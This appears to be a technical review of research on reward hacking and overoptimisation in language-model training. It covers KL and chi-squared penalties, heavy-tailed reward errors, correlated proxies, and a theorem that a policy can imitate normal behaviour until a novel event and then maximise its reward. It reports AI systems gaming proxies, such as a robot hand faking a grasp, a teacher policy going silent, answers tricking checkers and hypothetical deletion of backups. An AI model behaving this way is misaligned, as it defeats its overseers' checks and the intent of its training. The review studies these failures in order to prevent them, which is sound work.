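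One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot with an untrained network falls over, leaving the world about as good as before. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be terrible for people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

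Marklund and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with practically any fixed reward of this kind will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers provide an impractical amount of information about what they want. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since a coding agent that acted at random on an energy company's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results.

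If designers describe their wishes in a message of k bits, a proxy built from that message contains at most k bits of information about the true reward. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons provide less than 40 kilobytes. This may be far too little for an agent that can reach a vast number of outcomes. But a reward model built from a pretrained language model has also learned from a huge amount of human text, which should count as part of the message.

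This conclusion is much more pessimistic than a gain that levels off at 3.9 standard deviations, even though both analyses treat optimisation as selection with limited information. They differ mainly in how bad an arbitrary choice is. For Aouad and colleagues, a blind choice among the candidate answers is as good as the base policy on average, so useless optimisation does no harm. For Marklund and colleagues, an arbitrary outcome is far worse than the present world, much as Yudkowsky thinks a future without human values would be. A learned prior makes the milder case more likely as long as the search stays among outputs that the base model would plausibly produce, since most of those are harmless, but it gives no such protection when an agent can reach any outcome.

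### Ensembles, fresh data and a limit set by the data

To catch a proxy's errors, developers can train several reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree. They can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain flawed answer. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it only once in 100,000 cases, and the lowest score is sound in the rest. If they have all learned the same mistake from the same labels, they overrate it together in 10% of cases, and the ensemble is no better than one model.

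Researchers who tried ensembles of reward models in the 2022 setup saw less overoptimisation and better gold scores, even with 25% noise in the labels. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023, cited by Rafailov and colleagues) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is

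R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k)

which is β·d·log k higher than with a single round. They did not measure this gain, and the formula can't hold for many rounds. On the same assumptions, the highest attainable gold score is proportional to k, so a hundred rounds would make it a hundred times higher. The formula is too steep near the starting point, and every new round would benefit from that steep start again.

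New answers are not enough to keep quality from falling without new labels from a trustworthy source. Raychev and colleagues had their models write new stories throughout training, but a fixed proxy judge compared the stories, and quality still fell from its peak on average.

The easiest remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL limit of about log(pM), because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, this means the number of samples can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But p is a parameter of the simplified model and is hard to estimate for a real reward model, so developers would still have to find the right starting level for the limit by experiment. Stopping in time also can't raise peak quality, which requires better data or a better proxy.

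### What a gold model leaves out

Comparing a proxy with a gold model measures the gap between the two models, but not the gap between either model and human judgement. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments miss overoptimisation caused by the gap between the gold model and human judgement. Human labels can also miss what people want. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

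The gold judge for creative writing was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories. We know less about how well it judges the stories that optimisation produces. In one setting with a direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A judge that reads two stories at a time can easily miss repetition that someone reading twenty would notice. When a different and larger AI judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The advantage of direct judges may therefore partly reflect the preferences of the gold judge, which also answers directly and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the proxies.

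As with the control models for molecules, a gold model can't reveal mistakes it shares with a proxy, so quality as people see it could peak earlier than the gold curves suggest. The models behind the 2022 curves were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models might do so, and warned that their formulas might then no longer hold.

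## What does a penalty for departing from the model guarantee?

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty improved quality no more than stopping early did. However, the penalty has a theoretical advantage because we can calculate the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly, and see from the formula which errors the penalty prevents.

### The base model, reweighted

Training with a KL penalty searches for the policy π that maximises

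average over π of r(x) − β·KL(π||q)

Here r is the proxy reward, q is the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Consider the policy

π*(x) = q(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/q(x)) + β·log Z. If we put this in place of r(x), the objective becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(π||π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is highest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the base model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, where x is a whole sequence of states instead of a single text.

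Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayesian inference, with q as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. If β is 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Halving β squares the probability, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive. Filtering is the extreme case in which the evidence is certain. Steering an image generator with p(x)·p(y|x)^s also follows this formula, with s equal to 1/β.

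To see what the penalty protects, we can compare two outputs under the best policy, as He and colleagues do:

π*(x₁)/π*(x₂) = q(x₁)/q(x₂) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β)

An output that the base model can't produce stays impossible, whatever its reward. This rarely helps with language models, since they usually give every text some probability. But the penalty also makes it hard for rare outputs to become common. A one-in-a-million output needs a reward about 14β higher than all the others to appear half the time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no output can become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as common.

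The penalty also preserves the base model's faults, including any that come from imitation, and the penalty's strength, β, is hard to choose. When He and colleagues trained a small network to find several clusters of high-reward points, the reward hardly rose when β was large, and the network collapsed onto only some of the clusters when β was small.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why the average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula does give this relation in the simple case where the rewards of base-model outputs follow a bell curve. If the curve has standard deviation σ, reweighting moves it up by σ²/β without changing its shape. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2β²), so the average reward rises by σ·√(2·KL).

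The weakness of the Bayesian reading is that the rewards it treats as evidence can be unreliable. Korbak and colleagues point out that the people who compared texts in two well-known projects agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. A careful Bayesian would give less weight to less reliable evidence, but β discounts every reward equally.

### A large error at a small price

Suppose a base model produces a certain worthless text once in a million samples, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000, while all other rewards are close to zero. A policy that produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model gains about 10 in average reward. Its divergence from the base model is

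0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats because it averages the log ratio over the policy's outputs, and 99% of them are nearly as probable as before. The worthless text is 10,000 times as common, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 9.2, and the text makes up only 1% of outputs. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would raise the average reward by only 0.4.

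Best-of-n would need about 10,000 samples to make the text this common, which would give a divergence of up to 8.2 nats. The same change in a flaw's frequency can therefore involve very different divergences, depending on what else the optimisation changes.

A larger β could make the worthless text rarer, but it would also limit useful improvement. Keeping the text to 1% of outputs would require a β of about 110. If the rewards of the sound outputs had a standard deviation of 1, reweighting with this β would raise their average reward by less than 0.01. With β at 10, the policy would produce almost nothing but the worthless text.

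### What heavy tails do to the penalty

An error of 1,000 is extreme when other rewards differ by about 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the danger depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true objective and X is the error. X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal distributions and power laws have heavy ones.

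Their first theorem says that if a heavy-tailed reward has a finite average under the base model, some policy achieves an average reward as high as we like with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The proof constructs such policies by raising the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, since each of those rewards exceeds t. The cost is at most roughly

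(c/t)·log(1/P(X > t))

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as the threshold rises. The next table shows the divergence for two example distributions with c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL if P(X > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(X > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
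| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the power law, the way to add 10 to the average reward with the smallest penalty is to produce an extremely high reward very rarely, but with the exponential distribution, making the outputs rarer and more extreme doesn't reduce the penalty. Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

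Kwa and colleagues also prove that the gain in a light-tailed quantity shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So if the true objective V is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy rewards although V is no better than under the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result holds however the errors are related to V.

Changing the optimisation method does not necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only outputs whose proxy reward is at least t. They assume that V and X are independent, that X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, the average V of the accepted outputs returns to the base model's average as t rises.

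The chance that an output passes the threshold shows why. If the error has the 1/t³ tail and the threshold is 1,000, an output with V = 10 is only 3% more likely to pass than one with V = 0. Nearly every output that passes does so because of a huge error, so selection hardly favours high V. If the error instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 10, an output with V = 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0.

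The favourable theorems apply to this second case. If the errors have light enough tails and are independent of V, and V has no upper limit, stricter filtering raises the average V without limit. Weakening the KL penalty does the same if V is also light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues say that real rewards probably violate the independence assumption, and that the theorems become false when it is relaxed in the obvious ways.

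In their counterexample, V follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. The errors average zero at every level of V and have light tails. However, nearly every output that passes a high threshold has V between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, so the average V does not rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because outputs with V near 1 need smaller errors to pass. If the large errors affected only outputs with V between −3 and −2, the average would fall to −2, so strict filtering would give worse outputs than no filtering.

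Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence best explains why quality fell in the 2022 experiments, even though the newer reward models they examined seem light-tailed. They also acknowledge that the 2022 models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the newer models.

### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, and the rewards looked roughly like a bell curve. The Pythia model's rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked roughly like a bell curve, while Starling's rewards for such strings were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the chatbot's texts because a chatbot is a more realistic base model than a generator of random tokens.

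They also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. The best one had a reward of about 2.24, compared with −0.33 for the chatbot's average text, but its log-probability under the chatbot was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in reward at a divergence of 13.35 nats. Best-of-n with 1.7 million samples has roughly the same divergence and would surely improve the reward far more.

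These results are encouraging, but they would probably look the same if Starling had made the one-in-a-million error. A sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6% chance of containing such an output. The search could find rarer texts, but it looked for high reward without trying to keep divergence low. A fluent text with a somewhat lower score could become common with much less divergence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could search only a small part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and that a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

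To test the effect of heavy-tailed errors, they ran best-of-n on artificial numbers, with up to 65,536 samples. The standard deviation of V was 2 and that of most of the errors was 1. With bell-curve errors, V kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, V rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the fall began at around a hundred or a thousand samples. When the error's tail was heavy enough to make its variance infinite, V never rose noticeably above zero.

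Kwa and colleagues then trained a language model, Pythia 1B, on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training program adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a fixed target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it produced texts crammed with the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They do not claim that every heavy-tailed reward leads to this, and they note that clipping the rewards to a limited range would have prevented it.

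The theorems show that bad policies with high rewards and low divergences exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues stress that these are only one kind of high-scoring policy. With a fixed β, they expect both the reward and the divergence to keep growing, and V may grow too. They consider a cap on the KL divergence more dangerous. Once the average reward is high, a policy at the cap can gain more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, and may even sacrifice quality to make room for them under the cap.

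Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out unbounded gains but can distort the goal. A trading program with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large. Clipping is less of a problem when the task is naturally pass or fail. Rewards for language models, as He and colleagues note, often depend on something verifiable, such as whether a mathematical solution is correct or a program compiles.

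The ratio formula implies that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps passing answers in their original proportions. Suppose the original model solves a problem honestly in 10% of attempts and tricks the checker in one in a million. Honest solutions then remain 100,000 times as common as tricks after optimisation. But if the problem is so hard that the original model solves it honestly only once in a billion attempts, and it still tricks the checker once in a million, tricks outnumber honest solutions by a thousand to one. If β is small, most of the optimised model's answers to that problem are tricks, even though the reward never exceeds 1.

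### A penalty that grows faster

Other measures of divergence react more strongly to rare outputs. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence χ²(π||q) is the average of (π(x)/q(x) − 1)² over samples from the base model. For any quantity f, the difference between its average under the policy and its average under the base model equals

average over q of (π(x)/q(x) − 1)·(f(x) − average of f over q)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The shift in f is therefore at most σ·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of f under the base model.

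If f is the reward model's error, the bound limits how much that error can inflate the average reward. It holds even when the errors depend on quality or have heavy tails, as long as σ is finite. A policy that produces the one-in-a-million text 1% of the time has a χ² divergence of about 100 from the model, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. The error is 1,000 with probability one in a million, so its σ is about 1. The bound therefore allows a gain of 1·√100 = 10, which is what the policy achieves. If χ² were limited to 1, the text could appear only about once in a thousand outputs.

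Developers would still have to know σ. If they estimated it from a sample that contained none of the worthless text, their estimate would be close to zero, and the bound would look much safer than it is. Very large harms are also a problem, even when they are very unlikely. An act with a base probability of one in a trillion that does a billion units of damage has a σ of 1,000, so even a χ² of 1 allows 1,000 units of harm on average.

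*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds such a penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a one-line change, replacing log(π/q) with π/q + log(π/q). If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an output up to about exp(R/β) times as common as it is under q. With the new penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β, up to a constant. When R/β is 20, exp(R/β) is about 485 million and 1 + R/β is 21.

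The new method provably does nearly as well as any policy that the base model covers well. The quantity C = 1 + χ² measures coverage, and a lower C means better coverage. The number of comparisons the method needs to match a policy grows with that policy's C. For ordinary DPO, the number can grow with the largest C of any policy the model could represent, because training might drift towards that policy.

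The guarantee assumes that rewards are bounded by R and that the model can represent the best policy. It also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R is 5, because comparisons provide little information about answers that people almost always prefer or reject. The best β depends on unknown properties of the task, and the paper does not show how to find it from data.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues apply a χ² penalty without any training. They draw n answers and accept or reject them with probabilities that imitate the penalised policy. On the same school mathematics problems where best-of-n lost accuracy at large n, this method did not decline. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that relies on an imperfect reward model can avoid a loss of at least

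¼·√(C·ε²)

compared with a good policy of coverage C, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on base-model samples. With an error of 0.001 and a C of 100, the loss is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A better penalty can stop extra search from doing harm, but it can't recover information that the reward model lacks.

### How good does the proxy have to be?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the same inequality into a guarantee about the true objective. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets. The two rewards may disagree completely elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does.

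If g is the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then the gain in true reward, measured in the same way, is at least

(g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

This guarantee holds for every policy that only meets situations the base policy sometimes meets. It is useful only when g is larger than the second term. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) if no two outputs tie. If the proxy reward also follows a bell curve, we can calculate the correlation needed to rule out harm.

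| Samples drawn (n) | Proxy gain g | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

Even a poor proxy is enough for light optimisation, but best-of-1,000 requires a nearly perfect one. A proxy worse than the bound requires may still work well, because the bound allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors. Laidlaw and colleagues say the theorem can help developers avoid reward hacking but can't guarantee an improvement.

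For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the policy and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there, instead of comparing only their choices in each situation. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy in any one choice, but over many steps the patient's glucose can leave the healthy range.

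They tested both measures, with KL and χ² penalties, in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control. They also tested them on a chatbot, with a large reward model standing in for the true objective. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed, and without a penalty the controlled cars blocked an on-ramp so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, where higher is better.

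| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, choices only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ², choices only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
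| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

All the penalties prevented the collapse. For glucose, changing what the penalty measured mattered far more than replacing KL with χ². A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later situations to reach, so the two choices of what to measure are equivalent. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so this is weak evidence that χ² works better for language models.

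Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty based on its results on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that developers can't do this because they don't know the true reward. The paper's method trains the policy against the worst reward function that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. Compared with the earlier method, it achieved better worst-case results and similar true rewards, but developers still have to choose r.

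Both methods need a second neural network to estimate how much more often the policy reaches each situation than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the original version had trained this network too little, and its policies still reached situations the base policy never met. More training made this happen much less. In the pandemic and glucose simulations the network flagged no such situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have missed rare ones. That would be a serious fault, because a χ² penalty gives more protection than KL only if the network detects the rare situations.

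## Can an imitation of a trusted person be optimised into acts that person would never take?

Outputs that the base model can't produce stay impossible under a KL penalty. If the base policy were a trusted person who would never disable a safety system, the optimised policy would never disable one either. But developers don't know the person's exact probabilities, so they use an imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution removes the protection. Their argument applies even if the reward has no heavy-tailed errors.

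### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Let p be the person's behaviour, q the imitator's and π the optimised policy's. Training the imitator lowers KL(p||q), while the penalty limits KL(π||q). RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that the direction of the KL divergence depends on whether the samples come from the data, as in supervised training, or from the policy itself, as in reinforcement learning. We care about KL(π||p), the policy's divergence from the person, but neither step controls it.

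With ordinary distances this would not matter much. If Alice lives a mile from Bob and Bob lives a mile from Carol, Alice lives at most two miles from Carol. This rule is called the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not obey it. Suppose the person deletes the company's backups in one decision out of a trillion, the imitator in one out of a thousand and the optimised policy in half of them. Then

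KL(p||q) ≈ 0.001 nats, KL(π||q) ≈ 2.8 nats, KL(π||p) ≈ 13.1 nats

If the person never deletes backups, the last figure is infinite and the other two hardly change.

Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, obeys the triangle inequality. But Cohen and colleagues prove that it makes a worse constraint. Under a limit on total variation, the only acts that become more probable are those that maximise the expected reward, even if the base policy is the trusted person. With a limit of 0.01, the policy can move 1% of its probability to the best-scoring act, even if the person would never take it. A limit on KL divergence from the person would rule out that act. The risk under a KL limit therefore comes from the imitator, and depends on how much probability it leaves on acts that the person would never take.

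### Why the imitator can't rule such acts out

Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to each of many possible models of the person. Whenever the person acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that act, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions, so it gives an act some probability as long as any model with a positive weight does.

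In the simplest case, the only unknown is how often the person takes a certain act, and all rates are equally likely at the start. If the person has never taken the act in n decisions, the imitator gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. A policy that is certain to take the act in that next decision has a KL divergence from the imitator of 13.8 nats after a million decisions and 20.7 nats after a billion. Each tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 nats.

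The theorem uses a learner with a far broader set of models, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its models are all possible computer programs, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. The description length K of anything is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of careful reasoning with very few assumptions.

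Such a learner gives more probability to simple behaviour. "Reply with nothing from now on" takes far fewer bits to describe than the habits of a particular teacher, so the learner needs more evidence to rule it out. If a change of behaviour adds 20 bits to a description of the person, the learner assigns the change about a millionth of the probability it assigns to no change. A policy can then switch to the new behaviour with a KL divergence from the learner of about 20 × log 2 ≈ 13.9 nats.

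### An unprecedented event

The theorem concerns what happens after an unprecedented event E, meaning something that has not occurred before in the learner's history, such as the first message dated 2030. Let U be the reward function. For any value below the highest that the learner considers achievable, some policy exceeds it while its divergence from the imitator, summed over all its later actions, stays below about

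(K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d) · log 2 nats

Here d is a constant that depends on the programming language, and u is a number that encodes how close the policy must come to the maximum.

The proof starts with any program s that models the person. We can build another program, s′, that behaves exactly like s until E happens and then maximises U. This takes k = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d extra bits, so s′ starts with at least 2^(−k) times the weight of s. Until E happens, both programs give the same probability to everything the person does, so the ratio of their weights does not change. This is true for every s, so when E occurs, programs that now maximise U hold at least 2^(−k) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the maximising policy gives it. If we divide the maximising policy's probability by the imitator's, the logarithm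 of the result is at most k · log 2, however long the sequence is.

If k is 30 bits, the total is at most 20.8 nats, or about 0.02 nats per action over a thousand actions and 0.00002 over a million. The history before E matters only through u, and the length of u's description grows at most roughly with the logarithm of the history's length.

The divergence over a whole run is the divergence up to some moment plus the expected divergence after it. A policy can therefore copy the imitator perfectly until something new happens, then start maximising U with all of its permitted divergence still available. This is harmful only if maximising U is harmful, but people add the penalty because they suspect that it is.

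More data does not solve the problem, because no amount of ordinary conduct before E can distinguish s from s′. Data can help by using up the simple events, so that any new event takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In the proof, reaching step number T counts as an event, and some enormous values of T, such as 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions. The proof therefore does not show that a simple new event will come soon enough to matter in practice. However, new years, products and laws arrive all the time, and many of them are easy to describe.

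A χ² penalty would penalise the switch much more heavily than a KL penalty, because it depends on the ratio π/q rather than its logarithm. If k is 30 and the imitator gives the switch only the minimum probability that the theorem guarantees, the ratio is about a billion for a policy that always switches. A KL budget of 21 nats would allow that policy, whereas a limit of 1 on the χ² divergence would allow the switch in only about one run in 33,000.

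### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of their argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, the original Mixtral wrote the student's lines and a policy in training wrote the teacher's. They also used the original Mixtral as the base model for measuring the policy's divergence. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as a reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

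They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. This penalty became negligible when the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, but a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They then gave each conversation a strict total budget of 10 or 20 nats, which the policy could distribute across tokens in any way.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier rated as neutral, earning 0.5 each. Empty exchanges are so short that fitting more of them into a conversation can increase the total reward. If a warm exchange takes 30 tokens and earns 1, a conversation has room for 8 of them and earns 8. If an empty exchange takes 8 tokens, the conversation has room for 32 and earns 16.

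The policy used much of its allowed divergence from Mixtral in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds very little divergence. The policy also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges and added almost no divergence after the first time. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy could not fit in the change of spacing and was less consistently silent, though it still used nearly all of its allowed divergence on silence.

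GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older chatbot model, then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. It usually chose the less optimised teacher for both, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
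| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

### Ten nats for a whole conversation

A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but it lets a policy do in every conversation something the base model does as rarely as once in about 22,026 conversations (e^10). With 20 nats, the limit is once in about 485 million.

The average per token is also misleading because a policy can make a lasting change that adds to the total only once. Suppose the change adds 14 nats at the start and nothing afterwards. The average is then 0.05 nats per token over 256 tokens but 0.00014 over 100,000, even though a larger share of the longer text comes after the change. A limit on the average also becomes too loose as the text gets longer, since 0.05 nats per token allows a total of 5,000 nats over 100,000 tokens.

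Cohen and colleagues checked this by doubling the length of the conversations to 512 tokens while keeping the total divergence budget the same. The average divergence per token halved, but the teacher did not become more like the base model. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as common as before, and with 20 nats they were more common. Developers should therefore consider the total divergence over a task, particularly for agents that work for many hours.

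### How much the experiment supports the theorem

Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in as many as one in 22,000 real conversations would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict.

This is a guess about the data, and other explanations are consistent with the arithmetic. A policy that is silent in only half of its conversations can stay within 10 nats of the base model even if the base model is silent in just one conversation in two billion. Some web pages, such as language worksheets, also contain blank lines of dialogue. A perfect model of such pages would sometimes continue a conversation with blanks, and a policy could exploit this too. The experiment does not distinguish Mixtral's errors from strange behaviour that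 Mixtral copied correctly.

It also leaves one premise of the theorem untested, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem requires policies with nearly the highest reward to have short descriptions, which they do if the reward function has one. Silence was probably close to the best strategy and happened to be simple, but with another reward the best strategy could be elaborate. Many rewards come from large neural networks, and if such a network takes a billion bits to describe, the theorem's limit is nearly 700 million nats. No developer would allow that much, so an ordinary budget might still prevent the worst behaviour. Some simpler policy may earn nearly as much reward, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

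The experiment was also small. Cohen and colleagues trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Each policy added a single trainable layer to Mixtral, which is weak by today's standards, and nothing unprecedented happened in the conversations. They say that neither the base model nor the training was strong enough to test the theorem directly. I think the experiment is good evidence that a policy can use a modest budget to lock a language model into simple, unwanted behaviour, but weak evidence about a capable agent that waits for a new event.

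A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Combining several scales of detail helps against such attacks, so the commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the text looks normal. A teacher who never speaks would look strange in a summary even if each blank line carried little penalty. The commenter did not test the idea, and judging the summary would require a model of what is normal, which an optimiser could also exploit.

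### An imitator that takes the lowest estimate

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from a more cautious imitator, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes. This pessimistic imitator also keeps a weighted set of models, but it assigns each act the lowest probability that any serious model gives it, instead of the average. A model is serious if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

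Suppose the leading model has 99.9% of the weight and assigns a 1% probability to deleting the backups, while a rival with 0.1% of the weight assigns it zero. The weighted average is just under 1%, so a policy that always deletes them has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the average. If α is 0.0001, both models have enough weight to be included when taking the minimum. The minimum probability is then zero, so no finite KL limit allows the policy to delete the backups.

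The guarantee takes two steps. If the true model of the person starts with weight w, it remains among the serious models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the pessimistic probability ν(x) of any act x is no higher than the person's own probability p(x). Replacing ν with p can therefore only lower the logarithm of π(x)/ν(x), so

KL(π||ν) ≥ KL(π||p)

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it never does what the person would never do. Programs that start maximising after an unprecedented event can no longer make an act more probable, because the minimum can't exceed the act's probability under the true model. Cohen and colleagues sum this up as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

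Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator by itself in a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 possible models of the employee. At one point the most probable model gave a certain recommendation a 22% chance and another serious model gave it 11%, so the imitator used the lower figure. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the employee about 487 times on average, roughly 4% of the requests, and no client left.

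The theorem on how often the imitator asks is much weaker than this result. It bounds the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking. The bound is finite, so questions must eventually become rare. But if all the models start with equal weights, the bound for the travel agency is about 2 × 10^50, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any agency will exist. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda did not know whether a tighter bound was possible.

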